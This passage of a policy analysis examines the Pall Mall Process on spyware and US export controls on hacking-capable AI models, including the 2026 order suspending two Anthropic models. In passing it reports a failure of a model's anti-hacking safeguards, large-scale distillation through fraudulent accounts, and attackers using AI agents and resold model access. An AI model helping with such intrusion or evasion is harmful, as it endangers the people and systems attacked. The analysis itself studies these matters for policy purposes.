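Fourteen governments endorsed the guidelines at a conference that drew representatives of 43 countries. Martin names six of them (Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan), all of which also support the Code. He writes that 15 of the Code's 27 supporters did not endorse the guidelines, for reasons that are unclear. If all fourteen endorsers supported the Code, that number would be 13, so his figure is correct only if two of them did not. Either way, about half of the governments that had accepted rules for themselves did not endorse these rules for companies.

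### The critics and the replies

Neither text includes penalties. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that without an accountability mechanism the Code is "a mere declaration of intent". She also thinks governments are unlikely to accept such a mechanism, because many, especially those with poorer militaries and intelligence agencies, consider these tools important to national security. A stricter code might therefore have attracted fewer signatures.

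The process has no reporting system, which would be a smaller step. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are taking measures at home but there is no clear way to track them. Britain and France hold quarterly workshops for the Code's supporters and say they intend to monitor progress. Implementing both texts is next on the agenda. Outside groups may do some of the monitoring. In a July account for CyberCercle (2025), Léonard Rolland wrote that civil society was already organising to follow up on the promises states had made in Paris.

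Some campaigners wanted the guidelines to require a kill switch, a technical means of shutting a tool down. The guidelines do not require one, so compliance with the duty to halt support depends on the vendor's willingness to give up a paying customer. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now regretted the absence of a kill switch but said her group would keep working with the process. She described the guidelines as the product of states, companies, ethical hackers and civil society with often contradictory views.

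The list of industry participants at the founding conference in London includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and BAE Systems, but not NSO, Candiru or Intellexa, the vendors with the worst records. Critics fear that NSO could use participation in the process to repair its reputation and weaken the case for restrictions against it. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process will not consult companies that are under sanctions, subject to restrictions for irresponsible conduct or facing legal proceedings in participating states. Excluding such companies avoids that risk, but makes it doubtful whether those most in need of rules will feel bound by them.

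According to Martin, participants have also complained that Britain and France want to restrict other states' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries. The Code's warning against undue market restrictions partly addresses this complaint. The French foreign ministry has offered the assurance that the guidelines do not question uses that states "consider legitimate", but this is less helpful because it leaves each state to judge its own conduct.

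Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur, raised a more basic objection, telling Panagiotopoulos that the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to "an embrace of use". She also finds the Code too vague about states' human rights obligations, and says organisers bring in civil society at the last minute. Diplomats attribute the tight deadlines to international demand for quick action. Paulus sees a benefit in the openness that troubles Ní Aoláin, because drafting the Code started new debates inside governments. Pytlak said that early versions of the company guidelines leaned towards national security, and that negotiation balanced this better with human rights.

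### Evidence that governments have changed

*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), an annual assessment by the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, cites a study that found little evidence that any signatory of the Code had changed how it handles intrusion tools. Spyware companies were still present or had infrastructure in seven of the signatories (the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Ireland).

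The coalition was relaying research by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, which presented the study to the Ukrainian parliament. The council examined companies that develop, license or support technology for remote access, data extraction and covert surveillance, according to dev.ua's *Two-thirds of the largest producers of cyber-espionage tools are outside international control*. It concluded that 21 of the 31 largest producers operate outside international regulation, particularly in Israel, India and Russia.

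A survey of companies can show where vendors are, but it is a poor test of whether governments have changed their behaviour, because the Code allows a lawful trade and a vendor's presence does not breach it. Comparing licences, contracts and prosecutions before and after April 2025 would be a better test, but governments publish too little for anyone to do this properly. The study also appeared only about a year after the Code, which left little time for the new rules to take effect.

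Both organisations had an interest in the result. The Tech Accord represents more than 155 technology companies committed to a "no offense" principle, according to its comments on the draft Code (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2025). Its members include Microsoft and Cisco, whose products attackers try to break into, and the group runs a campaign against "cyber mercenaries". The Ukrainian council had drawn up recommendations on cyber sanctions. However, Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia* quotes a Ukrainian member of parliament, Pavlo Frolov, who wanted Ukraine to join the process.

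Signatories' records since 2025 are mixed. The United States lifted some of its Intellexa sanctions eight months after it joined the Code, and its Paragon contract became active again. Poland has brought charges in its surveillance inquiry, though nothing suggests that the Code prompted them.

### Enforcement by buyers and licensing officials

The French foreign ministry argued in November 2026 that a voluntary code is not "an optional code", because a government gives its word before its peers, its industries and its citizens. Journalists and opposition parties can cite such a promise. But it puts less pressure on a government that keeps its spyware use secret, and none on the 29 governments that attended the November conference without endorsing the guidelines.

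The stronger argument is that governments can enforce the standards through powers they already have. Martin reports that pressure on companies is expected to come from the states that buy the tools and license their export. An official could refuse a contract or a licence to a vendor that does not vet its customers, which would make the guidelines mandatory in practice. SIPRI's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) aims to help the Code's supporters apply such controls to CCICs. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants states to go further, with binding conditions in public contracts and eventually enforceable law.

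This approach works best on vendors that want to sell to signatory governments or that export from those countries. *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, predicts that the market will probably split between vendors that serve the Code's supporters and vendors that serve governments at high risk of abusing the tools. A vendor in Israel or India can still lose customers in Europe or the United States, but its export licence comes from a government that has made no commitments under the process.

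### Artificial intelligence in the texts and at the November meeting

The London declaration does not mention artificial intelligence. The Code's preface has one sentence on it, in which the supporting states acknowledge that AI can help defenders detect and repair attacks. They also expect AI to make intrusion tools more widely available, increase the threat from irresponsible use, and make the tools harder to monitor and regulate. None of the Code's 47 practices is specific to AI.

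AI had become a more pressing subject by November 2026. Starks reports that its possible effect on the process was a key topic at the conference. The French ministry said participants would continue their work as AI, the automation of certain functions and new business models raised new questions for governments and companies.

The 2024 working definitions do not make clear whether an AI model counts as a CCIC. They cover the products of "cyber intrusion companies", meaning businesses that sell ready-made means of breaking into computers, and "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies". A general-purpose model that can find flaws and write exploits might fit the second phrase, even though its developer sells it mainly for other work. The participants described the definitions as illustrative and expected to revise them as the process went on.

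## Applying export controls to AI models that can hack

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that can find software flaws and write exploits. The American company Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme, could use it. The programme had roughly 200 member organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

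Both are hosted models, which stay on the developer's servers while customers use them over the internet. The other main kind is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals inside the United States and those on its own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched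 both models off for everyone that night.

Officials acted after learning of a reported failure in Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the failure was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

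Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases by leading developers. The company still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

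The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. It is not publicly known whether the earlier dispute influenced the order.

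The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list held over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under export control, and Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait.

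On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and, according to DW, committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. By September Lutnick was telling an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

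### How the order differed from a blacklisting

NSO's Entity List entry restricts what suppliers may send to a foreign company, while the June letter restricted where an American company, Anthropic, could send its own product. Anthropic lost every user of its two newest models within hours, whereas NSO could still sell Pegasus the day after its listing, and the damage to its business built up over years.

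The letter to Anthropic also involved less procedure than an Entity List entry. A committee of several departments votes on Entity List entries, and the government publishes them. The letter was private, and Kessler testified that it did not go through interagency review or need to. Lutnick could also withdraw it himself, whereas removing NSO from the list requires a unanimous committee vote. That may help explain why Anthropic's restrictions ended after 18 days, while NSO was still on the list more than four years after it was added.

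Speed and secrecy make the letter a strong bargaining tool. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing and that the letter imposed it anyway, with less process. Supporters of the Pall Mall Process hope that licensing officials will put similar pressure on spyware vendors, though in that case there are published guidelines to cite.

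### Whether remote use is an export

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two powers the letter cited. One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it sees no precedent for a rule against every foreigner in the world. Earlier "is informed" letters typically dealt with semiconductor sales to particular customers in China.

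Both powers require an export of some kind, and it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein first considers the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which are the clearest case of controlled technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly.

The model's answers might also be subject to export controls. US rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter named the models and no category of answers. It also didn't specify which controlled items the answers would help someone make or use, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

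On access to the model, the precedents favour Anthropic's customers. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating the remote use of software as outside export controls, so long as the user receives no code or controlled technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely potential access to technology does not "release" it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

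Commerce's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it enough questions and training a rival model on the answers. This is called distillation. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes recover the programmer's instructions from object code, yet US rules don't count showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export.

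The order ended before a court could decide whether remote use of a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026), and Commerce withdrew it a week later. The same question is unsettled for spyware that vendors run on their own servers for customers abroad, so a ruling that remote use is an export could have affected that spyware too.

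In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that restricts the remote use of advanced chips by controlling their shipment, without declaring remote use to be an export. A supplier now needs a licence to ship such chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position without overturning it. The rule also formally deleted the control list entry for AI model weights, which a Biden-era regulation had created and the Trump administration had never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

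### Controlling an ability, or only what a model adds

Even with clear legal authority, officials would need a test for deciding which models to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, describes two. Under the "incremental-risk" test, a government asks whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools allow. Under the "capability-based" test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify controls, even if other models have it too.

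Anthropic relied on the incremental test in its defence, saying that other public models had comparable abilities. If that is true of a model, controlling it places a heavy burden on its maker and users but does little to hinder attackers. The argument for the broader test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model after discovering a problem, although it can't recall exploits that people have already made with it.

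Officials may drift towards the broader test because it is easier to apply. Measuring what a model adds requires current knowledge of every rival tool worldwide. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, already evaluates leading models before release, but Hoefer notes that there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. The 2013 Wassenaar controls were also too broad, because they defined intrusion software by what it does and so covered researchers' tools. A capability-based rule for AI would cover far more, since nearly every leading model has some sensitive ability.

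### The case for borrowing from spyware policy

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) makes the fullest case for applying the lessons of spyware controls to AI. It mainly argues that lists of companies and countries stay fixed while corporate structures change. Spyware vendors responded to export controls by moving from one jurisdiction to another, and the article argues that Chinese technology groups could do the same.

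Its example comes from a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list limits what the Defense Department buys, and contractors have to comply, but export law doesn't stop an American developer from selling AI services to the subsidiaries. A parent company in China could therefore use an American model through its Singapore office without anyone breaking export law. The article does not show that any of the three did so.

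Each developer sets its own limits. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI blocks access from China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections. In June it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

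The parallel with spyware is looser than the article suggests. QuaDream was already subject to export controls, which its partner in Cyprus may have helped it escape. The Pentagon's list does not impose export controls on AI services, so a Singapore subsidiary gets around, at most, the developers' own rules about which countries they serve. The gap is real, but it comes from the lack of a government rule.

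The Atlantic Council's first recommendation is to regulate the whole market by making resellers and business customers disclose who really owns them. It suggests building on the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Even in force, the rule would not cover a subsidiary whose parent faces no export restriction. The November chip rule is a better model because it treats a Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent as Chinese.

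Ownership tests can miss companies that work together but have different owners on paper, as QuaDream and its Cypriot partner did. False identities are even harder to catch. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. If so, the accounts averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges each, and none had to name Alibaba as its owner.

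The article also recommends that officials track individuals, because spyware founders and staff often reappear at new companies. This would work better for small specialist firms, such as QuaDream, which had two founders from NSO, than for a company with as many employees as Alibaba. Another proposal is to extend the Treasury's screening of American investment abroad, which mostly concerns semiconductors, to companies developing offensive AI. An American firm bought Candiru after it was blacklisted, which is a good reason to extend the screening.

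Finally, the Atlantic Council calls for action with allies, since rules that bind only American developers achieve little if Chinese laboratories can work around them from abroad. Singapore would be an important partner, but it has not signed the Pall Mall Code. In the meantime, Washington still names companies individually. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that officials suspected a Singapore data centre company, Megaspeed, of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. On 23 November, Commerce put seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their names, according to the Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

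### The case against

The main critics of the June order raise objections that apply to any plan to control AI models as exports, though they do not discuss spyware. The R Street Institute says export controls work only where there are physical checkpoints. Inspectors can read a serial number or visit a warehouse, but with a hosted model they have an email address and an internet address that the user can disguise. An American customer can also forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

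This argument holds for sorting users but not for stopping supply. A hosted model does have a checkpoint, which its developer runs. Anthropic cut off users worldwide in one evening because every request went through systems it controlled. EU officials have also refused many export licences for intrusion software, which has no serial number either.

SIPRI supports export controls on AI as one tool among several, but says that officials have trouble seeing transfers of software and data and may need forensic audits to prove a violation. Controls generally exempt software in the public domain, which seriously limits their reach over open-weight models. SIPRI also warns that controlling every widely useful model would badly disrupt trade and AI development. It proposes that states say which uses of AI should trigger controls, and add specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, to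 their control lists.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that rivals will fill any gap left by American export controls. He counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities close to America's, and says China has announced two or three programmes that find flaws about as well as Mythos. Customers who fear another sudden ban can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off.

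Tests by American and British government institutes suggest that open-weight models catch up with the leading US models after a delay. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading US models. An earlier open model, GLM-5.2, had averaged 11. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The delay could be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws.

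The June order also took tools away from defenders. R Street quotes a security researcher who said that, if national defence was the aim, the government had "scored an own goal". The partial relief of 26 June went to American organisations, so defenders in allied countries went without Mythos 5 for longer. Security researchers made a similar complaint about the Wassenaar controls, but it is stronger against the June order. Blacklisting NSO, by contrast, did not take away anything that banks or hospitals used to protect themselves.

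### Spyware beside hosted and open-weight models

The two kinds of AI model differ from each other at least as much as they differ from spyware.

| | Commercial spyware | Hosted AI models | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | About 50 known vendors, plus resellers and brokers | A few leading developers, plus resellers | A few leading developers, but anyone can pass on a copy |
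| Type of customer | Mostly governments | The public, companies and governments | Anyone, often unknown to the developer |
| Legitimate use | Police and intelligence work only | Mostly ordinary work, including security testing | Much the same as hosted models |
| Ability to revoke access | Partial: the vendor can end support, and patches disable old exploits | High: the developer can cut off users within hours | None once someone has downloaded the weights |
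| Ease of copying | Difficult, though leaks happen | Difficult, though distillation can reproduce some abilities | Very easy |

A licensing officer can study the few governments that want to buy a spyware system, but nobody can study hundreds of millions of AI users this way, so checking customers falls to the developers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes developers as "de facto gatekeepers" whose commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

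Anthropic now gives some customers more access to its models' abilities than others. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is open only to organisations that have passed the company's checks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber abilities on some of its more widely available models. With Fable 5, the company began keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The Pall Mall guidelines call for similar checks and monitoring by spyware vendors. A developer that hosts its own model is well placed to carry out such measures because it can see requests and stop answering them. But as with spyware vendors, outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's account of how strictly it applies them.

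Attackers have found ways around such checks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Their use of resold access supports the Atlantic Council's argument for regulating resellers, and their use of open models supports Lewis's point about substitutes. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Restricting the most capable models would probably have done little to prevent these attacks.

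The developer of an open-weight model can take precautions only before releasing it. According to TechInformed, the American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it and gave it network access. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.
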